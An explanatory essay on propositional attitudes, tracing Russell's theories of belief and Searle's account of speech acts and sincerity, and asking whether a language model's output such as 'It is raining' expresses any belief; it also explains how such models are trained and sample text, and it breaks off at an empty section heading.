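# Propositional attitudes, what utterances express, and whether language models have beliefs

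## The sentence, the speaker's state of mind and the language model

A propositional attitude is a state of mind such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case. Reports of these states usually contain a that-clause, as in "Galileo believes that the earth moves" or "Pia hopes that it will rain." Philosophers of mind use propositional attitudes to explain what people do, and philosophers of language use them to explain what people mean, since someone who makes a sincere statement normally lets others know what she believes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce sentences of the kind people use to state their beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether the models have any beliefs that these sentences express.

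Take the sentence "It is raining", and suppose that five sources produce it in Leeds on the same wet Tuesday afternoon. A woman looks out of the window, sees the rain and tells her flatmate. In another house a man who has not looked outside since the morning, and who thinks that it is still dry, says it to stop his brother from going out. The railway station plays a recording that an employee made months earlier. Someone types a question about the weather in Leeds into a language model that has no weather data of any kind, and the output is "It is raining". Someone else puts the same question to a model that first retrieves a weather report, and gets the same three words. (A well-made chatbot without weather data would more likely output that it cannot tell. Suppose that this one does not.)

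The sentence is true in all five cases, though the liar tells the truth by accident and the model without data is right by luck. A listener who knew only the words could not tell the cases apart.

### Sentence, proposition and attitude

The five sources all produce the same sentence, a string of English words that anyone can repeat. Each case has its own utterance, which is the production of those words on one occasion. The difference matters because the sentence alone is neither true nor false. The same words are true in Leeds on Tuesday and false in Cairo on Wednesday. The philosopher P. F. Strawson built a theory of reference on this point. According to the MIT handout *Strawson & Donnellan on Referring & Denoting*, he held that the meaning of a sentence resembles a set of directions for using it, and that truth or falsity belongs to the use.

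The woman tells her flatmate that it is raining in Leeds that afternoon. Philosophers call what she says a proposition, which is what the that-clause picks out and can be true or false. A German visitor who says "Es regnet" at the same window expresses the same proposition. Philosophers disagree about whether propositions exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) lists four uses of the word (bearer of truth, object of belief, referent of a that-clause, meaning of a sentence) and cites David Lewis's suspicion that nothing could fit them all. Bertrand Russell, who helped to introduce propositions into philosophy, later decided that there were none. One can use the word without settling the dispute, as most philosophers do.

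The content of a sentence or state of mind is what it represents as being so, or as to be brought about. The woman's statement and her belief have the same content. An attitude is a stance towards a content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form of an attitude report as "S A that P", where S is the person, A is the attitude and P is a sentence that expresses the proposition. A and P can vary independently. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition, as when the woman believes that it is raining, a gardener wants it to be raining, and the organiser of an outdoor wedding fears that it is. One person can also have the same attitude to many propositions. The woman believes that it is raining, that her umbrella is in the hall and that snow is white, though she is probably not thinking about snow.

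Something other than content therefore distinguishes one attitude from another. If the street turns out to be dry, the woman has made a mistake, but the gardener has only failed to get what he wants. Beliefs also have typical causes and effects. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the belief that it is raining usually comes from evidence, such as seeing rain, and the believer then treats it as true when she reasons and decides what to do.

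### Explaining an action by a belief and a desire

The woman takes her umbrella when she leaves the house, presumably because she believes it is raining. For that belief to lead her to take it, she must also believe that an umbrella keeps the rain off, and she must want to stay dry. A neighbour who shares her belief about the weather but enjoys getting wet may leave his umbrella at home, and one who wants to stay dry but thinks the rain has stopped will leave his at home too. So nobody can predict an action from a belief alone, or infer a belief from a single action without assuming something about what the person wants. This makes it hard to define a belief by the behaviour that goes with it.

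Donald Davidson called the pairing of a belief with a desire a "primary reason", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, and he argued that such a reason is also a cause of the action. Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe had denied this, holding that giving someone's reasons makes sense of an action or justifies it, which is different from finding its cause. Davidson's view has largely prevailed, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*.

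Speaking is an action and can be explained in the same way. The woman says "It is raining" because she believes that it is and wants her flatmate to know. The liar believes that it is not raining, but says the same words because he wants his brother to stay indoors and believes that his brother will trust him. The station's recording is explained by the beliefs and desires of the employee who made it and the manager who decided when to play it, and nobody attributes a belief to the loudspeaker. A language model is a harder case. Engineers can describe step by step how it produced the words without mentioning beliefs or desires, but this does not show that it has none, since a description of a person's nerve cells would not mention any either.

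### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Apple" can be one token, while "unbelievable" may split into "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the list of possible tokens, the vocabulary, before training, and *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) puts its typical size at around 100,000. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) defines the model as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For the sequence "The capital of Germany is", a good model returns a high probability for "Berlin".

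The function is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list layer by layer using the surrounding text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate this with "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the network has to connect "it" with "class". The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the activations depend on the text the model is given. The context window is the limited stretch of text the model can use at once. It holds the user's question, the earlier conversation and whatever part of the answer the model has already produced.

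To get a whole answer, software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a complete string is the product of the steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(x_k\mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

Picking a token in this way is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are picked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a question about Leeds and the words "It is", the model without weather data gives "raining" a probability of 50 per cent, "dry" 30 per cent and "sunny" 20 per cent. A temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of "raining" rises to about 66 per cent at $T=0.5$ and falls to about 42 per cent at $T=2$. At $T=1$ the probabilities are unchanged, and half of all runs would produce something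 other than "raining". Each output is therefore one draw from a distribution, and someone who wants to know what the model "thinks" about the weather has to decide whether to look at the draw or the distribution.

The weights come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and score it on the probability it gave to each token that came next. The score, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the next word was "raining" and the model gave it 50 per cent, the loss is 0.69; adjusting the weights to raise the probability to 60 per cent lowers the loss to 0.51. Repeating such adjustments over trillions of words produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training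 it further on examples of good replies, and then on human rankings of its outputs, so that it favours replies that raters find helpful, honest and harmless. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter on top of them.

Many current models also learn in post-training to produce a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate steps that comes before the answer. The steps enter the context window, so later tokens can depend on them. This lets a model solve problems that require too many successive steps for a single pass through the network. Millière and Buckner caution against being too quick to read the passage as a transcript of the model's reasoning. In some experiments they cite, the logical validity of the steps had surprisingly little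 to do with whether the final answer was right.

The model that retrieves a weather report also has a tool. Its output includes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software around the model (Liu uses the common name "harness") carries out the request and appends the report to the context. The model then continues from the longer text, and if the report is of rain, the probability of "raining" may rise from 50 per cent to nearly 100. The two models in the example can have exactly the same weights and differ only in a few lines of text in the context window.

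### What next-token prediction leaves open

As an account of the mechanism, it is accurate to say that a language model only predicts the next token, and Lin accepts this. It doesn't follow that the system cannot reason or know anything, though people often dismiss all of the above on that basis. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy". They argue that it overlooks post-training, which optimises the model for other things besides prediction, and that it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does.

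The second mistake is more serious because it also applies to base models. A training objective determines which predictions score well, but it doesn't specify how the network should make them. For example, a model might have to predict the verb after "The keys to the cabinet". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would favour "is" and do badly on sentences like this. One that tracked the grammatical subject would favour "are". Both are next-token predictors, and only studying the trained network can show which one training has produced.

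There is also a mathematical reason to expect next-token prediction to improve more than single tokens. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if a test can distinguish a model's text from real text by examining several tokens at once, then the model's loss on single tokens can be reduced. Training a model to lower that loss therefore also pushes it to get longer passages right. The theorem is about the text, though, and has no bearing on whether the network that produced it understood anything.

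Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that the word "just" is also wrong about what these systems are for. They compare them to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to redesign it for play. Post-training, they argue, has likewise turned predictors into answerers of questions. This seems right, but we cannot tell what goes on inside a thing from what it is for. Their other argument is more useful here. One model may be good on baseball and hopeless on baking, while another is the reverse. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain the difference, and an explanation has to mention what each has learned. Murray Shanahan, the computer scientist they argue against, does insist that prediction is what a language model does, as a matter of engineering. But he adds that prediction is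 enough to solve reasoning problems the model has never seen, so he does not treat the description as a limit on ability either.

Later results support him on that point. Liu reports that in July 2026 the Anthropic mathematician L. Alpöge used the model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps. Proof-checking software confirmed it within a day of the announcement. Tools make the system differ even more from the predictor. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

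It also doesn't follow from impressive output that a system has a mind. In a 1981 thought experiment, the philosopher Ned Block pointed out that a giant table of stored conversations could in principle produce intelligent replies by looking them up. Language models are not such tables, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. But sceptics still argue that they mostly fill in between familiar examples, and we can't tell from the training objective whether the sceptics are right.

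### Three questions about the output

When a language model outputs "It is raining", the words may have content, in that they are about the weather in Leeds, or they may be marks that only the reader takes to be about it. The station's recording has content on any ordinary view because an English speaker made it for other people to understand, but no person produced the model's sentence for the occasion.

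Meaningful output does not by itself show that a system has attitudes. The words in the recording are about the weather, although the loudspeaker believes nothing. A language model's output could likewise have content without the model having any beliefs or desires.

Even if a language model has propositional attitudes, its output may not express them. A liar's statement about the weather has a clear content, but it presents him as believing the opposite of what he believes. John Searle's account of sincerity deals with this gap between expressed and actual belief in people. The gap could be different in a language model, because the model might have a state that deserves to be called a belief and still produce sentences that the state did not influence.

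## Russell on what kind of fact a belief is

We can't easily decide whether something has beliefs without some view of what a belief is. Bertrand Russell (1918) approached that problem as a logician in his lectures *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, where he asked what form a fact has when it is the fact that somebody believes something. He gave the lectures in London early in 1918, and *The Monist* printed the fourth, which deals with belief, in January 1919.

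Russell compared his kind of logic to a zoo that should contain every form of fact. The simplest, which he called atomic facts, consist of one thing with a quality or several things in a relation, such as Leeds being north of London. The word "or" does not require another form of fact, because if "it is raining or it is snowing" is true, the rain or the snow makes it true. He thought that belief did require another form.

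Russell was discussing a belief as it occurs in one person's mind at one moment. For example, someone asks what day it is, you answer "Tuesday", and you believe that it is Tuesday as you answer. A report of such a belief has at least two verbs, "believe" and the verb in the that-clause, and sometimes more ("I believe that Jones thinks that Socrates is mortal"), but it reports a single fact. We can't split "Jones believes that Socrates is mortal" into a fact about Jones and a fact about Socrates, because Jones could have the belief even if Socrates were immortal.

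### Why a belief is not a relation to a proposition

"Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio" looks like "Othello distrusts Cassio". There is a person, a relation and something at the other end of the relation, which in the case of belief would be a proposition, $p$:

$$B(\text{Othello},\ p)$$

Russell argued that nothing suitable could stand in the place of $p$. In the play, whose characters he treats as real people, Othello wrongly believes that Desdemona loves Cassio. There is no such fact, so his belief cannot be a relation to it. The object of his belief cannot be the fact that she does *not* love Cassio either, because her attendant Emilia rightly believes that Desdemona is faithful, and the two beliefs would then have the same object.

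That leaves a false proposition, and Russell had once believed that such things exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Logical Atomism* explains that in 1903 he took a proposition to be a complex that exists independently of any mind and contains the very things it is about. The proposition that Venus orbits Neptune contained the two planets and the relation of orbiting. A true proposition was a fact. But it is hard to see how orbiting could unite Venus and Neptune in a complex unless Venus did orbit Neptune, and if false complexes exist alongside true ones, it is hard to say what is special about truth. Treating propositions as things also led to logical paradoxes. Suppose a person's only assertion at some moment is that everything he asserts at that moment is false. He has then asserted something that is true if it is false, and false if it is true.

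By 1918 Russell could no longer believe in false propositions, which he called "these curious shadowy things". He thought a complete description of the world would have to mention people's false beliefs, but not false propositions as well.

His last step extends the argument to true beliefs. A belief has the same logical form whether it is true or false, so if a false belief is not a relation to a proposition, neither is a true one. There is therefore no single thing that Othello believes. Russell did not mind people talking as if there were, provided they knew it was only a convenience.

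Russell's case against false propositions rests on what he called an instinct of reality, and it works best against his own earlier view. If the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio had to contain her love for Cassio, it could not exist, since there is no such love. But if the proposition only represents Desdemona as loving Cassio, it can exist and be false, just as a false sentence can exist on a page. A philosopher who holds this view still has to explain what propositions are and how they represent anything, but does not have to believe in a non-existent love.

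### Belief as a relation to several things

Russell's first way out, some years before the lectures, was to give up the single object. In *Principia Mathematica* (1910), Whitehead and Russell held that "judgment has several objects and not one". Othello's belief then relates him to Desdemona, to loving and to Cassio, each taken separately:

$$B(\text{Othello},\ \text{Desdemona},\ \text{loving},\ \text{Cassio})$$

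Believing here is one relation with four places, much as giving has three (the giver, the gift and the recipient). The belief is true if Desdemona loves Cassio and false if she does not. All four terms exist in either case, so the theory does not need false propositions.

On this theory, the words "that Desdemona loves Cassio" no longer name anything. Russell called such a phrase an incomplete symbol, meaning that it contributes to a sentence without standing for an object. He had already treated descriptions this way. On his analysis, "The King of France is bald" means that exactly one person is King of France and that this person is bald. The sentence is false, and we can understand it without supposing that it is about a non-existent king.

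The multiple-relation theory has trouble with the order of the terms. Othello would be related to the same three objects whether he believed that Desdemona loved Cassio or that Cassio loved Desdemona. Russell answered in 1912 that believing arranges its objects in an order, so that the second belief is $B(\text{Othello}, \text{Cassio}, \text{loving}, \text{Desdemona})$. But loving also has a direction, from the lover to the loved. Putting Desdemona before Cassio in the belief does not make her the lover unless something connects the two orders. The simple form $B(\text{Othello}, p)$ avoids this problem because the proposition $p$ already has Desdemona as the lover, but Russell had rejected propositions as objects of belief.

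The theory also seems to allow people to believe nonsense. Put the famous handkerchief in the place of loving:

$$B(\text{Othello},\ \text{Desdemona},\ \text{the handkerchief},\ \text{Cassio})$$

This has the right number of terms, but nobody can believe that Desdemona handkerchiefs Cassio, because it is nonsense. Russell could have added a rule that the third term must be a relation. His student Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that a correct analysis would need no such rule, and he later complained in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* that Russell's theory did not make it impossible to judge nonsense.

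According to Hochberg's *Propositions, Truth, and Belief*, the theory reached its fullest form in Russell's 1913 manuscript on the theory of knowledge. Russell added a further term there, the logical form "something has some relation to something", which was supposed to show how the other terms fit together. It is hard to see how this helps, since the form is itself another term, and something still has to unite them all. Wittgenstein criticised the manuscript severely, and Russell never finished it.

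### Why "loves" has to be a verb

By the time of the lectures, Russell thought his earlier theory had mishandled the verb by treating loving as one more object alongside Desdemona and Cassio. He now called this "a little unduly simple". "Desdemona, loving, Cassio" is only a list. "Loves" has to occur as a verb, joining a lover to a loved one, to make something that can be true or false.

This was part of a wider change in his views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 1918, partly under Wittgenstein's influence, he denied that a relation could occur in a fact merely as one of the things related. On this view, a proper analysis of a sentence that seems to be about relations themselves must express those relations with verbs. For example, "Priority implies diversity" becomes "if one thing is prior to another, the two are different".

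In a false belief, though, the verb cannot connect its terms as it usually does. Russell tried drawing Othello's belief as a map, with one arrow for "loves" from Desdemona to Cassio and another for "believes" from Othello down to the first arrow. The map is wrong because the "loves" arrow connects the two names on the page, while no love connects the two people. "Desdemona loves Cassio" has the same form as "A is to the right of B", so a drawing can represent it, but Russell concluded that nothing in space has the same form as Othello's belief. He considered the belief a new kind of fact and credited Wittgenstein with discovering it.

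It is uncertain how much of this came from Wittgenstein. Early in 1914 he gave Russell a short typescript of notes on logic. The notes and the two men's conversations influenced Russell during the war, when Wittgenstein was in the Austrian army and out of reach. In *My Philosophical Development* (1959), Russell admitted that he was not sure whether the views he thought he had got from Wittgenstein were actually Wittgenstein's.

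Wittgenstein's own published account eliminates the believer. In the *Tractatus* he wrote that "A believes that p" has the form "'p' says p". One fact, such as an arrangement of words, corresponds to another because their parts correspond, and no soul or subject needs to stand in a relation to a proposition. Russell called the passage "very cryptic", and, among other things, it does not explain what makes an arrangement of words something that *Othello* believes.

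Russell offered no positive theory of belief in 1918. He was sure that a proposition could not enter a belief as a unit, and that the verb in the that-clause could not enter it as another object, but he did not say how a belief is put together. He also noticed that if "This is white" and "Two and two are four" differ in logical form, then believing one must differ in form from believing the other. He concluded that the apparent sameness of believing in different cases was "more or less illusory". This is awkward, because a person who believes both things seems to believe them in the same sense. Russell told his audience that on many points he had to be content, for the present, with pointing out difficulties.

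### The 10:25 train

The puzzle about the form of a belief arises only if there are such facts as beliefs. Russell took the American pragmatists William James and John Dewey to deny, in effect, that there are, since they used the word "belief" for a way of behaving. On this behaviourist account, to say you believe that there is a train at 10:25 is to say that you start for the station at a certain time, see when you get there that it is 10:24, and run. You need never be in a state of mind that consists in contemplating the timetable. Your belief was true if you catch the train, and false if you miss it because it left at 10:23.

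If this is right, belief involves no fact with two verbs. The relation between your behaviour and the train's departure has the same form as "this fact causes that fact". Russell conceded that the pragmatists would then also have a reasonable account of truth.

Russell also complained that they wrote as if what one believes in were an object, such as God or Homer. He thought a whole that-clause was needed to state a belief. If Homer never existed, a belief in him cannot be a relation to him, so their account could not explain false belief.

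But Russell found behaviourism itself hard to refute, and he was drawn to the doctrine that went with it, neutral monism. This is the view that mind and matter consist of the same material in different arrangements, as a directory can list the same people by address or by name. He liked it because it assumed so little. Milkov, in *Russell’s Conception of Propositional Attitudes in Relation to Pragmatism*, argues that Russell owed James much more in these years than people usually suppose.

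Russell still could not believe neutral monism. His main argument concerned words such as "this" and "I". In a purely physical world, he thought, no place or time would stand out from the rest. Yet each of us picks out certain things as *this*, and he did not see how a neutral monist could explain that. He did not claim to have proved the point, and for the rest of the lecture he assumed that beliefs exist.

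Whatever its force against neutral monism, this argument has little to do with catching trains, and the example has more obvious faults. As with the woman's umbrella, the running shows a belief only if the man also wants to catch the train. Nor is success a good test of truth. If the railway has cancelled the 10:25 but the 10:05 is twenty minutes late, the man gets his train and his belief is still false. (Modern dispositionalists, who also connect belief with behaviour, have more careful versions.)

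### "Propositional verbs" and "attitudes"

Russell suggested calling "believe", "wish" and similar verbs "propositional verbs". He admitted that the name was only for convenience, since he had just argued that these verbs do not really relate anyone to a proposition. He disliked the alternative "attitudes" because it is a psychological term. All the examples he knew were psychological, but he saw no reason to think that every verb of this logical form must be. He drew a comparison with Spinoza's God, who has infinitely many attributes, most of them unknown to us.

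He meant the name to cover more than belief. Russell thought that people can also desire propositions, and he put the oddness of saying so down to prejudice. In his example, if you want to get some sugar tomorrow and also believe that you will, what you want is of exactly the same nature as what you believe. He was inclined to treat perception and the will differently, because he thought that they relate directly to a fact and leave no room for falsehood.

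Russell objected to the word "attitude", but he had used it earlier in the same lecture, when he listed what else his question covered. In 1921 he wrote freely of the different attitudes a person can take to one content, such as expecting, remembering or fearing an egg for breakfast. He seems to have used the full phrase "propositional attitude" only in later work. EBSCO's *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth by Bertrand Russell*, a summary of his 1940 book, uses it for what statements like "A believes proposition p" report. By the mid-1950s other philosophers were crediting the term to him.

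### Belief as a feeling

Soon after the lectures, Russell accepted a form of neutral monism after all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to think that a mind consists of experiences and sensations connected by psychological laws. This left no separate self to occupy the first place in $B(\text{Othello}, \dots)$, so he needed another account of belief.

Russell gave a new account of belief in his lectures *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He held that what a person believes is something present in the person's mind, made up of images, words or sensations. He called this the content and distinguished it from the fact outside the mind that makes the belief true or false. If someone believes today that Columbus crossed the Atlantic in 1066, the content is in that person's mind today, and the belief is false because of a voyage in 1492.

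Russell held that believing is a feeling that goes with the content. Suppose you believe, without putting it into words, that it will rain. You have images of the look of rain, the wetness and the patter of drops, along with a feeling of expectation. The same images with a feeling of memory would be a belief that it was raining earlier. The feeling must also be directed at the images, because a person can remember one thing while merely considering another. Russell did not claim to be able to analyse these feelings, and he said little about what directing them involves.

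This account partly solves the puzzle about the verb. If you picture a room with the window to the left of the door, your image of the window is to the left of your image of the door, even if the real window is to the right. "To the left of" has its usual meaning here, but it relates images. Love is harder to explain this way, because Othello's image of Desdemona does not love his image of Cassio. Something else must represent the loving, and if it is the word "loves", we need to know how the word came to mean that.

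Russell reconsidered defining belief by its effects, but raised two objections. Someone asked to suppose that an escaped tiger is coming along the street will stay calm, while someone told that one *is* coming may not, and on this view that difference may be all there is to believing. His first objection was that people often believe things without acting on them, as when they think about history. His second was that if believing and merely considering have different effects, there must be some intrinsic difference between them.

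Even if there is such a difference, it need not be a feeling. It might be how the thought connects with the person's other beliefs and plans, which is roughly what many later philosophers would say. Feelings also don't easily explain beliefs that people hold without noticing them, and Russell thought most beliefs were like this. If you expect beer and taste tea, your surprise shows that you believed the glass contained beer, even if you never told yourself so.

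### What a sentence expresses and what it indicates

Russell said little about speech in his lecture on belief, but in *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940) he connected speech to belief by distinguishing what a sentence expresses from what it indicates. A man who shouts "Fire!" expresses his own state and indicates the fire. The woman in Leeds who looks out of the window and says "It is raining" expresses her belief and indicates the rain. Russell added that language also serves to alter the hearer's state, as when someone orders dinner in a restaurant to get the waiter to bring food.

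True and false sentences can both express beliefs, so what a sentence expresses must exist whether or not the sentence is true. Russell concluded that it must be something psychological or physiological, such as a complex image or an expectation. He called this a "proposition", reviving a word he had used in 1903 for mind-independent complexes. Sentences in different languages can express the same proposition in the new sense, and a person can have one in mind without thinking of any words.

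This gave him a new account of belief reports. When we say that A believes that B is hot, we mean roughly that A is in a state that would make him, if he spoke, say "B is hot" or other words that signify the same, such as "B a chaud" if he is French. The account can only be rough because people can lie. The liar in Leeds believes that it is dry but says that it is raining.

On Russell's definition, an utterance expresses a belief when making that utterance is one way of having the belief. The liar's utterance does not express a belief of his in this sense, though his sentence is still significant, because it is a sentence that could express somebody's belief. The recording at the railway station is significant for the same reason. (John Searle uses "express" differently, and holds that a liar expresses a belief he does not have.)

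Russell also came to think that the word "belief" covers several kinds of state. He imagined himself as a dictator whose secret police warn him that someone will try to stab him at five o'clock. At first he believes this because of their reports. A minute before five, he sees an enemy draw a dagger, and he expects the attack. He perceives it when the blade hits the chain armour under his coat, and afterwards he remembers it. His mental and bodily state differs each time, though he could use the same words to report what he believes.

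Belief reports also raised a difficulty for the principle of extensionality, which Wittgenstein had announced. According to this principle, the truth of any statement about a proposition depends only on whether that proposition is true. "It is not raining" obeys the principle, since its truth depends only on whether "It is raining" is true. "A believes that it is raining" does not seem to obey it because, as Russell pointed out, a man may believe some true propositions and not others.

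N. Dalkey suggested to Russell that the principle could be saved by saying that the words "that B is hot" describe what the sentence "B is hot" expresses. The sentence itself would then not really occur in the report. Russell concluded in 1940, and repeated in 1959, that sentences like "A believes p" do not show the principle to be false if it is strictly interpreted.

### Superman and Clark Kent

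Many later philosophers returned to the view that Russell had rejected, that a belief relates a person to a proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the received view of attitude reports. It appeals to philosophers partly because it explains simple inferences. If Iago says that Desdemona loves Cassio, and Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, then Othello believes something that Iago says. "Something" here seems to stand for a single thing that one man says and the other believes, and the multiple-relation theory doesn't include such a thing. Philosophers who accept the relational view disagree about what propositions are and how people come to be related to them. Jerry Fodor, for instance, thought that people are related to propositions through sentences inside the head.

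The relational view has a problem with names. Superman and Clark Kent are the same man, though the reporter Lois Lane does not know it. If Superman has lifted a car, then Clark Kent has lifted a car, because replacing one name with the other in a sentence like this does not change whether it is true. Belief reports seem to be different. "Lois believes that Superman is strong" is true, but "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" seems false.

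The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* raises a problem for the reply that the second report is true and only sounds wrong. It uses what Saul Kripke called the disquotation principle, which says, roughly, that if a person understands a sentence and accepts it sincerely and on reflection, then she believes what it expresses. Lois accepts both "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong". If a proposition contains the man himself and the quality of being strong, as it would have for Russell in 1903, then Lois believes both a proposition and its negation. Yet she has not reasoned badly, because she just doesn't know that Superman and Clark Kent are the same man.

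The multiple-relation theory does not help, because $B(\text{Lois}, \text{Superman}, \text{strength})$ and $B(\text{Lois}, \text{Clark Kent}, \text{strength})$ have the same terms. Russell's theory of descriptions is more useful. It was meant partly to explain how "Scott is the author of *Waverley*" can be both true and informative, and Russell thought ordinary names were abbreviated descriptions. If "Superman" is short for something like "the flying man in the cape" and "Clark Kent" for "the shy reporter at the next desk", "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" have different contents, and Lois can believe one without the other.

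Gottlob Frege had proposed a different solution before Russell. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both stand for Venus but present it in different ways, and Frege held that what we believe depends on both the thing and how it is presented. On either theory, a report of what Lois believes has to reflect how she thinks of the man. Some philosophers still prefer propositions that contain the man himself, and they accept that Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong. They say the report sounds false because it suggests that she would put it that way herself.

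## Searle on how an utterance expresses a state of mind

The American philosopher John Searle, unlike Russell, thought that a liar expresses the belief he pretends to have. Searle had studied at Oxford, where J. L. Austin influenced him (Jafarov 2019, *Intentionality and Perception*). Austin taught that saying something is a way of doing something. Someone who says "I bet you ten pounds" is betting, and someone who says "It is raining" is making a statement, which is also an act. Searle wanted to know which state of mind goes with each kind of act, and what connects them.

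### Force and content

Suppose a manager tells a clerk, "You'll be more punctual in the future." The clerk understands the words but may wonder whether this is a prediction, an order or a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* uses this sentence to distinguish two components of a speech act. The content is the proposition that the clerk will be more punctual, and the force is how the clerk is meant to take it. Searle wrote this as $F(p)$, with $F$ for the force and $p$ for the content.

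Force in this sense belongs to what a speaker does *in* saying something, which Austin called an illocutionary act. This act is distinct from the effects the speaker has on people *by* saying it. For example, you can urge someone to shut the door by saying "I urge you to shut the door", but you can't persuade anyone by saying "I persuade you to shut the door".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons against treating force as a part of the content that the speaker leaves out. On that view, the manager really said "I predict that you'll be more punctual." The first reason is that he would then contradict himself by adding "I don't mean that as a prediction", whereas the addition is merely odd. The second is that he would also have to put forward the longer sentence with some force, perhaps as an assertion. He would then really have said "I assert that I predict that you'll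 be more punctual", and so on without end.

Searle described states of mind in the same way, as $S(p)$, where $S$ is the kind of state, which he called the psychological mode, and $p$ is again the content. The woman in Leeds who looks out of the window is in the state Bel(it is raining), and the gardener who hopes for rain is in the state Des(it is raining). Not every state has a whole proposition as its content. A person can hate Harry, just as a football fan can shout "Hurrah for the 49ers!" without saying that anything is the case.

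The notation looks like the $B(\text{Othello}, p)$ that Russell rejected, but Searle read it differently. In *Intentionality* (1983), he held that a proposition is the content of a belief, or what the belief represents, not its object. He did not explain representing in simpler terms because he thought nobody could.

### Direction of fit and conditions of satisfaction

Searle took his main illustration from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a list from his wife that reads "beans, butter, bacon, and bread", and a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical. But suppose the man has bought pork chops instead of bacon. The detective can correct his list by crossing out "bacon" and writing "pork chops", but the husband can't put things right with his wife by making the same change to his.

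The detective is supposed to make his list match what is in the trolley, while the husband is supposed to fill the trolley to match his list. Searle called this a difference in direction of fit. Statements have the word-to-world direction, like the detective's list, while requests and promises have the world-to-word direction, like the husband's. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the husband's, so a dry street would make the woman in Leeds mistaken but would only disappoint the gardener.

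The conditions of satisfaction of a mental state or speech act are what must be the case for its content and the world to match. A belief or statement is satisfied if it is true, a desire if it is fulfilled, and an order if it is obeyed.

Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) sorts speech acts mainly by their purpose, their direction of fit and the state of mind they express. The table applies this classification to four familiar acts.

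| Speech act | Example | State expressed | Direction of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | "It is raining." | Belief that it is raining | Word to world |
| Request | "Please shut the window." | Desire that the hearer shut it | World to word |
| Promise | "I'll bring an umbrella." | Intention to bring one | World to word |
| Thanks | "Thank you for the lift." | Gratitude for the lift | None |

Thanks and apologies have no direction of fit because the speaker takes their content for granted. Someone who apologises for treading on your toe is neither informing you that he trod on it nor trying to make it happen. Requests and promises share a direction of fit, and Searle wanted to treat them as one class. He gave up because a promise obligates the speaker, but a request need not obligate the hearer.

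*Expressing an Intentional State*, a largely friendly response to Searle, includes direction of fit among the things its author does not really understand. Although the phrase is a metaphor and lists do not literally have responsibilities, the supermarket story gives it a fairly definite sense, because we can ask what someone would have to change to correct a mismatch.

Searle also identified a class of utterances he called declarations, such as "You're fired" and "I christen this ship the *Missouri*", which make something the case by declaring it to be so. They normally require an institution and a speaker with the right position in it. He thought most of them express no state of mind, so a person cannot lie by declaring war. An umpire can lie when he calls a player out, because the call is a factual claim as well as a ruling. If he believes the player was safe, he has lied, but the player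 is still out.

### The sincerity condition

In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle listed the conditions for performing various speech acts successfully and without defect. To make a statement without defect, a speaker must have some evidence for it, and it must not be obvious to both parties that the hearer already knows it. The speaker must also believe it, which Searle called the sincerity condition. Finally, the utterance must count as an undertaking that things are as the speaker says.

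A speech act still takes place when the speaker fails to meet the sincerity condition. Austin had distinguished such abuses from misfires, in which the act does not take place. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a misfire, someone with no authority stands in front of the liner *QE2* and says "I declare this ship the *Noam Chomsky*," and the ship keeps its name. But someone who promises to meet you for lunch with no intention of coming has still made a promise. He has abused the practice of promising, and you can complain to him when he fails to turn up.

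Searle therefore had to adjust his account. He first required that a person who makes a promise intend to keep it. To cover insincere promises, he weakened this to require only that the speaker take responsibility for having the intention. Similarly, a liar takes responsibility for having a belief.

Searle added that performing any speech act with a sincerity condition counts as expressing the mental state specified in that condition. Someone who states that it is raining expresses the belief that it is raining, whether or not they have that belief. The belief can be more or less firm. Searle put guessing that Bill stole the money in the same class as solemnly swearing that he did, and he allowed that the degree of belief may approach or even reach zero in some acts of this class, such as hypothesizing.

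### The two levels

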